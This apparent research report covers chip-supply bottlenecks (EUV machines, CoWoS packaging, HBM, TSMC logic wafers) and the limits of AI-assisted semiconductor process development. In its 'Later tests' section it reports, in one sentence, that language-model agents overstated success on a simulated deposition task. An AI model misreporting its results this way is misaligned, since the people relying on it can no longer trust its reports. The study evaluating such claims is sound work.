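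Even a much bigger increase in ASML's output would raise the number of machines chipmakers have only gradually. If ASML somehow made 220 machines in 2028 instead of 110, chipmakers would have about 645 at the end of the year instead of 535, or 21 percent more. The machines last for many years, which also protects chipmakers against a shortfall. If ASML delivered none in 2028, they would still have the 425 they already had.

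The figure for 2030 is much less firm, and part of the limit comes from business decisions rather than physics. Patel said that companies further down the supply chain tend to plan for less demand than their customers do. If an AI developer expects to need 100 units of capacity, and Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 10 percent less than the company before them, Zeiss prepares for 66. Customers have begun to sign long-term contracts and make down payments on machines, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, and the gap should shrink as they continue.

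ASML has good reasons to expand carefully. Khaleej Times reported that investors see more uncertainty after 2028. If demand stalled just after the expansion, ASML would have new buildings, thousands of trained people and too few orders. Customers have already once ordered only about half the machines it had prepared to make. Customers or governments could take over some of this risk by guaranteeing orders, and some customers are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

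Guarantees would work slowly, however. The first phase of ASML's new campus will take about three years to build, and shipping and installing the machines will take more time after that. If demand surged unexpectedly, the supply of new machines would therefore stay nearly fixed for two or three years. During that time chipmakers could upgrade their existing machines, use them for AI chips instead of other products, or move some layers back to DUV.

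## The AI chip shortage of 2023 to 2026: what grew quickly and what did not

AI developers first ran short of packaging, not EUV machines, and this limited the output of AI chips in 2024. Memory became the main limit in 2025, and advanced logic wafers are likely to be next. Supply of the three can grow at very different speeds, so how long a shortage lasts depends heavily on which one is scarce.

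### From packaging to memory to logic

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply goes to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, the four largest American designers of AI chips. It works backwards from chip sales, using die sizes, yields and the memory on each chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places the packaging bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then added capacity, and the share they used fell to 80 to 85 percent. Another Epoch AI estimate puts that share above 90 percent for 2025 as a whole, so the bottleneck may have eased only a little.

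HBM became scarce partly because each chip needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase.

The four designers also took over memory that had been going to China. In the last quarter of 2024, other buyers got about 38 percent of the HBM supply, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM. Going from 62 to 100 percent of a fixed supply would have given them about 60 percent more HBM.

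Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones, and that the share it assigns to other buyers may include unused capacity or errors in its model. The switch from packaging to memory could therefore have come a quarter or two earlier or later.

The supply of logic wafers was much less tight. The four designers used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers over 2024 and 2025, and 12 percent in 2025 alone.

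### Why packaging grew so fast

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures in this table are outside estimates. The figures up to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses. The later ones come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026), which cite different industry sources.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month |
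|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 | 106,000 to 130,000 |
| 2027, planned | 200,000 to 227,000 |

Capacity grew four- to sixfold in the two years to the end of 2025, but TSMC's logic capacity grew much more slowly. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, an analyst quoted the company's own chart, which shows combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity growing by 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. At that rate, it grows only 1.6-fold in two years. Chief executive C.C. Wei replied that the plans were now bigger, but gave no new figure.

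Packaging is easier to expand than chip fabrication because it is much less demanding. The finest wires on a basic CoWoS interposer are about 400 nm wide, and it has only a few layers of them, so TSMC can make it with older lithography machines instead of EUV. The work doesn't need a leading-edge fab either. In 2024 TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan and converted it for packaging.

Packaging machines used to arrive within three to six months of an order. Packaging also costs less than chip fabrication. Together with testing, mask making and some smaller items, it gets only 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion. New lines waste little, since yields for TSMC's CoWoS packaging are above 98 percent (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*).

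Even so, demand for packaging grew faster than capacity. In July 2026 Wei said that packaging was "so tight" that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he would welcome help from Intel's rival method. Tom's Hardware reports that packaging machines now take up to eight months to arrive, while *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a wait of at least seven to nine months. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC, but its production won't ramp up until the first half of 2028.

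Testing is becoming a limit too. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper. If Nvidia ships twice as many chips and each takes 3.5 times as long, it needs seven times as much testing capacity. Wei confirmed in July that testers were in short supply.

### Memory

HBM production is harder to expand than packaging because it starts with many ordinary memory wafers, which come from large, expensive fabs. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about three times as many memory wafers as 3 nm logic wafers.

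Memory makers can switch existing lines from standard DRAM to HBM, but this leaves less memory for phones and PCs. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as standard DRAM for the same number of gigabytes. If a company moved 10 percent of its wafers to HBM, its output of standard DRAM would fall by 10 percent, and it would gain HBM equal to only about 3 percent of its former output. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Wei suggested PC makers might lower their specifications to use less memory.

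Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and the memory makers' building plans are consistent with that. In late 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to open its next large line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. SK Hynix planned to open the first cleanroom of its new complex at Yongin in 2027. After a fab's first wafers, the memory makers still have to raise its yield, stack the dies and get customers' approval, so these plants probably won't add much HBM before 2028.

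### Outbidding phones and PCs

The 11 percent share is the best evidence that logic was a less strict limit than HBM or CoWoS. Nearly all HBM and CoWoS capacity already went into AI chips, so making more of them required new capacity. Logic wafers also go into phones, PCs and network equipment, and Epoch AI argues that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding the companies that make those products.

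AI chip companies can easily afford to pay more for wafers. Suppose TSMC doubled the price of a 3 nm wafer from $20,000 to $40,000. A wafer yields about 23 working AI packages, so the cost of each would rise by about $870, or 2.5 percent of a selling price of $35,000. The same wafer yields about 576 working phone dies, so the cost of each would double, rising by about $35.

TSMC, however, negotiates how much capacity each customer gets instead of auctioning its wafers. Wei said in July that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold, as memory makers have done, but that his customers could not survive it. TSMC is reportedly considering price rises of 5 to 10 percent on advanced wafers for 2027, and up to 25 percent for customers that want more than their original allocation.

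AI's share of world wafer supply in 2025 may have been above 12 percent. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), AI accelerators provided a high-teens percentage of the company's 2025 revenue, or about $22 billion. Even if half of that was for packaging, the other half would buy about 600,000 wafers at $18,000 each, or 18 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of world supply. TSMC's figure includes designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, which may explain part of the difference. At either share, AI still had a lot of room to expand.

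### How much room is left

Nobody has published a measured AI share of advanced wafers for late 2026, so the table compares several partial measures. The last column gives the most that AI output could grow if total capacity stayed the same and AI took all the capacity each measure covers.

| Measure | AI share | Possible growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four designers, 3 to 5 nm wafers, 2025 | 12% | 8.3 times |
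| The same, if their use doubled or tripled in 2026 and supply grew by a quarter | 19 to 29% | 3.5 to 5.2 times |
| All AI-related chips, TSMC 3 nm wafers, 2026 | Just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| The same, 2027 | 86% | 1.2 times |

SemiAnalysis projected the 3 nm figures in March 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. They probably include server processors and network chips as well as accelerators, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. But they matter more for new chips, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving to 3 nm. The spare capacity at 5 nm helps only if designers keep making older chips or TSMC converts the lines.

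TSMC's sales are a more recent but cruder guide. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing provided 68 percent of its revenue and phones 21 percent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Moving all of the phone revenue to high-performance computing would increase that category by about 31 percent, but it grew by 46 percent in the two quarters to September. As Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out, the category is broader than AI. It includes PC processors, which AI chips could also displace, but also the server processors and network chips that AI data centres need.

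TSMC's revenue from phone chips has not fallen so far. It rose from an average of $8.8 billion a quarter in 2025 to about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue from high-performance computing rose from $17.7 billion to $31.8 billion. Phone makers may be paying more for fewer wafers, and the third quarter is usually strong for them. But most of AI's growth at TSMC seems to have come from new capacity, higher prices and better use of existing lines rather than from cuts to phone-chip production.

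The memory shortage may still free logic wafers for AI chips. SemiAnalysis called the phone industry a "release valve" because expensive memory raises phone prices and reduces sales, and TSMC can then use the spare wafers for AI chips. Phone revenue fell by 4 percent in the second quarter but rose by 10 percent in the third, so it was not yet in steady decline.

TSMC can also convert machines from one process to another. According to Rißka's *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*, it is turning 5 nm capacity into 3 nm capacity in Taiwan and upgrading older fabs to 5 nm or 4 nm. It has also moved some 3 nm process steps to other fabs, which is why SemiAnalysis expected effective use of the 3 nm lines to exceed 100 percent in late 2026. These methods work within existing buildings, but they use up capacity elsewhere, so converting 5 nm capacity to 3 nm doesn't add to the total.

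### TSMC's building programme

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. In October it kept that budget but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

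It may struggle to spend that much. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend another $19.4 billion in the last quarter to reach even the bottom of the range. The most it has spent in any quarter of 2026 so far is $15.7 billion. Spending could rise in the last quarter, because companies tend to pay many of their bills near the end of the year. If it still falls short, late deliveries of machines would explain the shortfall.

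TSMC's need for machines rose much faster than its budget. Deputy co-chief operating officer Cliff Hou said at the Semicon Taiwan trade show that by the end of March TSMC needed 1.5 times as many machines as it had estimated late in 2025, and by July 1.9 times as many. The midpoint of the budget rose by only 15 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026). Part of that increase went on higher prices for the same machines, Wei said in July. The most likely explanation for the gap is that TSMC will receive and pay for many of the extra machines in 2027 or later. Banks already expect TSMC to spend much more in 2027, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

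The building programme consists of 13 plants in Taiwan and six abroad, according to Xataka (2026). Not all 19 will add logic capacity, because Wei's own count for Taiwan includes packaging plants. He also described building the Taiwanese plants over "the next several years", so they aren't all at the same stage.

Most of the relief from the 3 nm shortage will come in 2027 and 2028. One new 3 nm fab in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The second Arizona fab is due to start between those two. TSMC also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

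The later Tainan fab has a surprisingly short schedule. TSMC announced it in October 2026, 15 to 20 months before production is due to start. Taiwanese fabs in the 2010s took an average of 21 months from the start of construction. TSMC may have started work before the announcement. If it didn't, and production starts on time, a company that repeatedly builds the same kind of fab in one place can expand faster than most estimates.

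TSMC's executives have given different accounts of what limits the programme. In June Wei said that machines for making advanced chips were in short supply because their makers couldn't get enough components. In July chief financial officer Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans. In September, according to Xataka's second-hand report, Hou named skilled construction workers as the biggest challenge in both Taiwan and the United States.

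These statements can all be true. TSMC may have set its plans to match the machines and workers it expects to get, so the plans could proceed without delay and still fall short of demand. Hou reportedly said that even all 19 plants would not be enough. Huang was also speaking to investors, who don't like to hear about delays. The worker shortage is believable because TSMC gave the same reason for its delay in Arizona in 2023, although unions there disputed it.

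A ready-made building would help with that shortage. TSMC is discussing whether it could use part of Terafab, on condition that TSMC runs the fab itself. It would still have to install the machines, which took 16 months at its first Arizona fab.

### Why chipmakers did not build earlier

TSMC could have started expanding sooner. Its capital spending fell from about $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 combined, during and after the pandemic shortage, to $60 billion in 2023 and 2024, when the AI boom began. Wei told analysts in April 2026, as quoted by SemiWiki, that fabs take two to three years to build and another one or two to ramp up. The lower spending of 2023 and 2024 is therefore limiting supply now.

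If TSMC had spent as much in each of those two years as it did in 2025, it would have spent about $22 billion more, perhaps $16 billion of it on advanced processes. At $600 million to $900 million for each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity (the lower figure comes from the original plan for Arizona), that $16 billion would have paid for capacity of 18,000 to 27,000 wafers a month. This is only 6 to 10 percent of world supply, but at least half of what the four AI designers used in 2025.

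Chipmakers are cautious because an idle fab loses money quickly. Suppose a $20 billion fab can make 30,000 wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 each. Its machines, with their cost spread over five years, plus staff and upkeep, cost about $3.5 billion a year however many wafers it makes. Materials and power cost another $3,000 a wafer. At 95 percent of capacity, the fab earns a profit of $2.3 billion a year. It breaks even at 57 percent, and at 50 percent it loses about $440 million a year.

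Memory makers suffer most from this, because their products are interchangeable and prices collapse when supply exceeds demand. After the pandemic boom, demand for phones and PCs fell just as new capacity became available. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, and SK Hynix had an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won (almost $6 billion) in 2023. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, SK Hynix said it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half. The HBM shortage began a little over two years later.

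Chipmakers also have reason to doubt their customers' forecasts. Wei said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." This can happen when several designers compete for the same sale. If three of them each expect to win half of the orders for AI chips, their forecasts add up to 150 percent of the market. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

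Doubts about demand remain. Asianet Newsable reported that investors sold shares in AI companies in October 2026 because they worried about the returns on this spending. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then. He also said that the schedule for TSMC's $265 billion investment in Arizona depends on the market, so the company can still slow down if orders weaken.

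Its competitors also held back. Rißka reports that Samsung expanded its logic production very slowly and that Intel postponed much of its expansion. Expanding was riskier for them because they had fewer customers and lower yields.

A shortage costs TSMC much less than a glut would. Its gross margin rose from 59.9 percent in 2025 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Building too little mainly hurts AI developers. TSMC may lose some orders to Samsung or Intel, but customers can't switch quickly. Wei says adopting a new foundry's process takes about five years.

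### Separating caution from physics

Caution affects when a company orders a fab, and physical limits affect how long it then takes to get chips. A rough calculation for 3 nm separates the two delays. Nvidia's forecasts made the surge in AI demand obvious in about May 2023. If TSMC had decided on an extra fab the next month, spent six months planning it, and built it in the 28 months that its main 5 nm fab in Tainan took, production would have started around April 2026. Instead, the first of the new 3 nm fabs will start production in the first half of 2027. Caution therefore accounts for 9 to 14 months of the wait, and planning and construction for 34.

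The caution was reasonable at the time. In 2023 and 2024 packaging was the main limit on AI chips, so an extra logic fab would not have produced more of them. TSMC was also busy building fabs for 2 nm. But EUV machines were probably available, since ASML shipped only about half as many in 2024 and 2025 as it had once prepared to make. A sudden decision to build today would face shortages of machines and workers, so an order placed now may take longer to fill than one placed in 2023.

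Physical limits were much weaker for packaging. Machines arrived within six months and TSMC could put them in existing buildings, so the company could have had far more capacity by the end of 2024 if it had foreseen the demand in 2023. Most of that first shortage came from misjudging demand rather than from difficulty in building capacity.

Money alone wouldn't have changed TSMC's decisions. It had $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, more than its budget for the year. In 2023 it lacked a guarantee that someone would buy the wafers. Customers have started to offer such support to memory makers, and some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. If they had signed contracts like these in 2023, SK Hynix could have had extra HBM lines running by about 2026. Contracts signed at the end of 2026 will mostly pay for memory that arrives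 in 2028 or 2029, unless SK Hynix already has a finished cleanroom for the machines.

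## AI used in process development: what faster research can and cannot speed up

Building new fabs and getting new machines takes years, but engineers can get more working chips from a fab's existing machines by improving the process. If AI helped them find and fix faults sooner, new processes would also reach good yields earlier. The best-known public test of this idea comes from Lam Research, an American company that makes etching and deposition machines.

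### Engineers against algorithms

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) had process engineers and algorithms compete to find a recipe for a plasma etch that makes a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. The recipe had 11 settings, including pressure, power, the flow of several gases and wafer temperature, and had to meet six targets at once. The hole had to be about 200 nm wide at the top and about 2,500 nm deep, with very little bulging or narrowing, and the etch had to be fast enough and leave enough of the protective mask.

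The contest took place in a simulator because real wafers would have been too expensive and variable for a fair comparison. Players submitted one or more recipes in a batch and received the six measurements and a picture of each hole. Each recipe cost them $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. The player with the lowest total cost won. Before the contest, the researchers tried 35,000 random recipes, and only about one met all the targets. Testing that many recipes on real wafers would have cost at least $35 million.

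Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They submitted four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress. The best senior engineer met the targets for $105,000, using 84 recipes in 21 batches.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and predicts how untried recipes would turn out and how uncertain each prediction is. It then selects a recipe to try next that looks either promising or informative. The three versions had no prior data on etching. Each started with 32 random recipes and then tried one at a time. The researchers ran each version 100 times and stopped a run once it had cost as much as the best engineer. Only 13 of the 300 runs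 beat the engineer. One run that they allowed to continue past that limit needed $739,000.

The researchers then gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to one of five handover points, with narrower limits on the settings, and let the algorithms finish the job. The table shows how often each version beat $105,000 when it worked alone and when it took over at the earliest handover point.

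| Algorithm | Alone | After the earliest handover |
|---|---|---|
| First | Under 1% | 20% |
| Second | 2% | 43% |
| Third | 11% | 42% |

Handing over later lowered the total cost up to the third of the five points, where the best algorithm's median was $52,000, about half the engineer's. Handing over later than that raised the cost again.

Engineers did better at the start because they knew roughly how plasmas behave and could rule out most recipes without trying them. The engineer's narrower limits on the settings alone made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to work. But close to the target, the settings affect one another, so a change that corrects the width may spoil the depth. Engineers who changed one or two settings at a time made slow progress there, while the algorithms changed many at once. After the third handover point, the engineer was paying for recipes that added little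 useful information.

The halved cost is probably close to a best case. Kanarik and colleagues chose the best algorithm and handover point after seeing the results, while a real team would have to choose both in advance. However, they compared the algorithms with the best of six engineers, which is a demanding standard.

Lowering the cost also doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose the engineer spent half of the $52,000 on batches of four recipes, and the algorithm spent the rest on batches of one. Together they would need about 18 batches, compared with 21 for the engineer alone. To save much time, the algorithm would have to propose several good recipes for each batch.

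Lam said in 2023 that it was using the lessons in its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development*, a copy of its press release. Lam doesn't appear to have published a similar comparison on real wafers. The summary of a later talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, called the simulator "not precisely predictive".

### Later tests

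The closest public test on real production wafers was on laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into dies. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Radboud University and ASMPT, which makes the dicing machine, let an algorithm tune 11 settings. Engineers decided how to weigh speed against strength and cut quality, and a technician ran the trials.

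The search took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer normally needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The algorithm's best usable recipe was 8 percent faster than the one an engineer had developed in the usual way. Leeftink and colleagues credit the new process with a 34 percent gain in speed, but that gain came only after an engineer had refined it. The algorithm therefore saved engineers' work rather than time. The engineer was more useful at the end than at the start, the reverse of Lam's result. Dicing is an unusually easy step to experiment on because a technician can inspect the cuts straight away.

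*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from Lam, claims a much larger improvement. Its method needed five tries to meet the etch targets from Lam's contest, compared with 84 for the best engineer and at least 20 for Lam's combined approach. But those five tries exclude earlier training on artificial data, and they were run on a simulated machine. The resulting recipe etched only about 6 nm deeper than the 2,250 nm minimum, so a small drift in a real chamber could make it fail.

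Language models might do better than Lam's algorithms in the early stage, because they have learned some chemistry and process engineering from textbooks and papers. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this on a simple task, using agents built on two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5. The agents tuned a simulated atomic layer deposition process, which grows a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas stops reacting once it has covered the surface, so the agents had to find the shortest doses that still covered it.

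The agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs, but some of those reports overstated the result. For one slow process, the GPT-5 agents that started from short doses stopped at an average of 86 percent of full growth. Their chosen doses also varied a lot between identical runs. The task had only two settings, compared with 11 in Lam's task.

*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve the rules for correcting lithography masks. Light blurs a pattern as it passes through a lithography machine, so engineers write thousands of lines of rules for distorting the mask to make the printed shapes come out right. The researchers had Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, edit these rules and test each change in commercial simulation software. After ten trials, the average worst error had fallen from 18.3 to 5.4 nm on one layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm on another. Bayesian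 optimization reduced it by less than half a nanometre on each layer, because it could only adjust existing settings, while the language model could add rules for particular shapes. The test used an academic 45 nm design kit, and the researchers did not print the results on a wafer.

Models also make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a fab. According to *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), when language models draft whole sequences of process steps, they include steps the available machines can't run or break limits on heat or contamination. The paper recommends connecting the models to software that enforces these constraints. Yanguas-Gil (2026) reports in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* that researchers have already connected agents to real laboratory equipment, including a deposition machine. He warns that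 in chip production, contamination or low yield can go unnoticed for several more steps.

No public result seems to show a 2026 frontier model developing a step for an advanced process on real wafers faster than engineers do. The lack of such a result is weak evidence that models can't do this, because chipmakers would have good reason to keep it secret and most of the published tests used older or smaller models. A current model could probably take over part of the engineer's early work in Lam's contest, but that would need to be tested.

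### AI tools in fabs

The largest reported speed-up is in computational lithography, the calculation of the distorted mask patterns. According to *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys report that graphics chips make some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster. Nvidia and Synopsys sell the products involved, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so none is a neutral source. Nvidia said in 2023 that a two-week mask calculation could be done overnight. Faster calculation helps when engineers change a mask, but the fab still has to make the mask and process the wafers.

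Fabs also use AI to predict measurements from a machine's sensor data, a method called virtual metrology. A fab can physically measure only some of its wafers, but the sensors collect data on every one. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) predicts etch depth at 89 places on a wafer. In 2023 the memory maker SK Hynix and its affiliate Gauss Labs said that virtual metrology had reduced variation in film deposition by a little over 20 percent. The seller and the customer belong to the same group, so an independent check would be useful.

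Defect classification means sorting images of faults, or maps of failed dies, by type. If an inspection machine flags 2,000 spots on a wafer and a technician needs five seconds for each, sorting them takes almost three hours, while software can do it in minutes. In 2015 researchers in Taiwan reported about 95 percent accuracy in classifying maps of failed dies from a real fab. But about 85 percent of the labelled maps in their public dataset show no pattern, so a program that labelled every map "no pattern" would be about 85 percent accurate. Accuracy on the rare patterns is more important, because a new kind of fault starts out rare.

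AI could also help engineers trace faults, because a modern fab produces more data than they can read. At 16 nm and below, one lot may go through 1,000 to 2,000 linked steps and generate 300 to 800 gigabytes of records, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*. Fabs used to keep only samples or averages. With full records, an AI system could compare every lot with every other and find some causes without new experiments. But it could not have found the bad photoresist at TSMC this way until yields fell, because no sensor measured the polymer.

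Process simulations replace some trials on real wafers. In Lam's contest, simulating one etch took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, while Lam estimated that a real trial cost over $1,000. Simulation saves wafers and money only if its results also hold on a real wafer.

The gains from AI for a whole fab are much smaller than those for single calculations. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that found 3 to 5 percent more output from some machines. *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, projects that AI could save the semiconductor industry nearly $134 billion within five to seven years if companies adopted it everywhere. Most of those savings could come without any process being ready sooner.

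### How much faster analysis shortens a learning cycle

AI can speed up the analysis in a learning cycle, including the choice of the next change, much more than the wafer processing. If processing takes P weeks and analysis takes A weeks, and AI makes the analysis s times faster, then

speed-up = (P + A) / (P + A/s)

Suppose wafer processing takes 12 weeks and analysis takes 4. Making the analysis ten times faster shortens the cycle from 16 weeks to 12.4, a speedup of about 1.3 times. Instant analysis would shorten it only slightly more, to the 12 weeks needed to process the wafers.

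But many experiments don't need a finished wafer. To test a new way of filling contact holes, a fab can deposit a film, print and etch the holes, fill them and measure the result. If this partial run takes 2 weeks, the cycle falls from 6 weeks to 2.4.

| Type of run | Processing | Cycle with 4 weeks of analysis | Cycle with 0.4 weeks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 weeks | 16 weeks | 12.4 weeks | 1.3 times |
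| Full, with priority | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Partial | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 2.4 weeks | 2.5 times |

Developing a process takes both full and partial runs. If a team needed 6 full and 20 partial runs, one after another, the work would take 216 weeks with ordinary analysis and about 122 with the faster kind. The team would finish 1.8 times as fast, almost two years sooner. Full runs would then account for 61 percent of the time, up from 44 percent, so further improvements in analysis would help less and less.

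The four weeks of analysis are an assumption, and some of that time may be physical work, since technicians have to cut through dies and photograph them under an electron microscope. If this work takes one week and AI doesn't shorten it, the gain falls to 1.2 times for a full run and 1.8 times for a partial one. But if most of the four weeks is spent waiting for a few overworked experts, AI could save more time than faster calculation alone would, because it could work on many problems at once.

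Wang applies the same kind of formula to designing and manufacturing a chip. In his middle scenario, design becomes four times as fast, verification twice as fast and manufacturing only 3 percent faster, which makes the whole project about 1.5 times as fast. His inputs are hypothetical, but the same effect appears in his results. Once the digital stages speed up, the slow physical stages take up most of the remaining time.

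### Changing the experiments

The arithmetic so far assumes that engineers run the same experiments as before. They could gain more by running different ones.

Priority lots reduce the time wafers spend waiting. If waiting makes up half to two-thirds of a 12-week run, a lot that never waited would finish in four to six weeks. A company can use priority lots without AI, but fast analysis makes them more worthwhile. Because priority lots delay other lots, a fab can use them widely only if it keeps spare machines.

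More wafers in parallel would let engineers test many ideas in one cycle. A speaker quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* said the key to raising yield quickly is solving several defect problems at once. One lot can carry 25 versions of a step, one on each wafer. Engineers can also vary several settings together in a planned pattern. Seven settings with two values each have 128 combinations, but a standard design can estimate the main effect of each setting from only eight of them. This works if the effect of each setting barely depends on the others, which was not true near the target in Lam's contest.

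With enough parallel experiments, engineers could in principle find five independent faults in one full cycle of 12.4 weeks. If each fault hides the next, they need five cycles, or 62 weeks, however many wafers they run. Parallel runs also use up capacity. Fifty experimental lots contain 1,250 wafers, which a 3 nm fab running at full capacity could otherwise sell for about $25 million. TSMC can afford that, but the lost chips matter to its customers during a shortage. Because yields vary randomly, engineers would also have to use some of the extra wafers to repeat earlier tests rather than try new ideas.

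Better-chosen experiments could save more time than faster analysis. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the total would fall from 160 weeks to 124. If it also reduced the number of full cycles from ten to five, the total would fall to 62. Lam's contest is some evidence that good choices can halve the cost of tuning one step, but it doesn't show that they can halve the number of full runs, which engineers mainly need for finding problems between steps.

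Partial runs have a similar weakness. A film may look perfect after two weeks and then change when a later step heats the wafer. An etch that works on a flat test wafer may stop too early on a real one, where the layers underneath make the surface uneven. Engineers can add some later steps to the test, but each one lengthens the run. Partial runs are therefore best for getting individual steps roughly right before a full run.

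### What simulation leaves out

If simulators were accurate enough, engineers could skip many of these runs. Lam's simulator was good enough for comparing players but far too coarse for developing an advanced process. To save computing time, it divided space into 25 nm cells, which are wider than the finest wires on a modern chip. Simulating the same hole with 1 nm cells would require over 15,000 times as many cells. The simulator's results also varied by about 2 nm from one simulation to the next.

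More computing power can shrink a simulation's cells, but it can't supply missing facts about the materials and the machine. A simulator needs inputs such as how readily each kind of particle in the plasma sticks to each surface, which depends on the state of the chamber walls. Engineers get these numbers by fitting the simulator to real wafers. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with only a few cross-section images, for a type of etching that makes deep holes and trenches. If that works well, each real wafer could make more of the later ones unnecessary. But a fit to one chamber or material may not hold for another, and new processes tend to use new materials.

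Simulation errors also build up from step to step. Suppose engineers simulate 100 linked steps, each with an error of 0.1 nm. If the errors are independent, the total is about 1 nm. If they all go in the same direction, the total is 10 nm, which is enough to close the gap between two wires.

Rare failures, such as one bad contact in a trillion, are harder still. If simulating each contact hole takes ten minutes, a million computers would take 19 years to simulate a trillion. Statistical shortcuts can greatly reduce the number of simulations, but only if engineers already know which random variations cause the failure.

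Simulation is most useful for questions about well-understood physics. In mask correction, for example, the optics follow known equations, so software can check a new pattern without a wafer. In etching and deposition, simulators can already rule out bad recipes, which saves partial runs. To replace many full runs, they would have to predict interactions across hundreds of steps.

### Faults that need volume or time

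Some faults appear only after a fab has processed many wafers. If a rare event ruins one wafer in 2,000, a team that runs 1,000 test wafers has only a 39 percent chance of seeing it. If an etching chamber begins to shed particles after 2,000 wafers, the problem won't appear in a chamber that has processed 500. AI could recognise the first signs sooner, perhaps from a slight change in a sensor reading, but the chamber still has to process enough wafers to produce those signs, and running ten chambers at once doesn't age any one of them faster.

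Reliability tests need elapsed time too, although heat makes the chips wear out sooner. The usual formula for the acceleration is

acceleration = exp((E/k) × (1/T1 − 1/T2))

where T1 is the normal temperature and T2 the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E, the activation energy, describes how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of wear. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C. The standard 1,000-hour test then represents about nine years of use.

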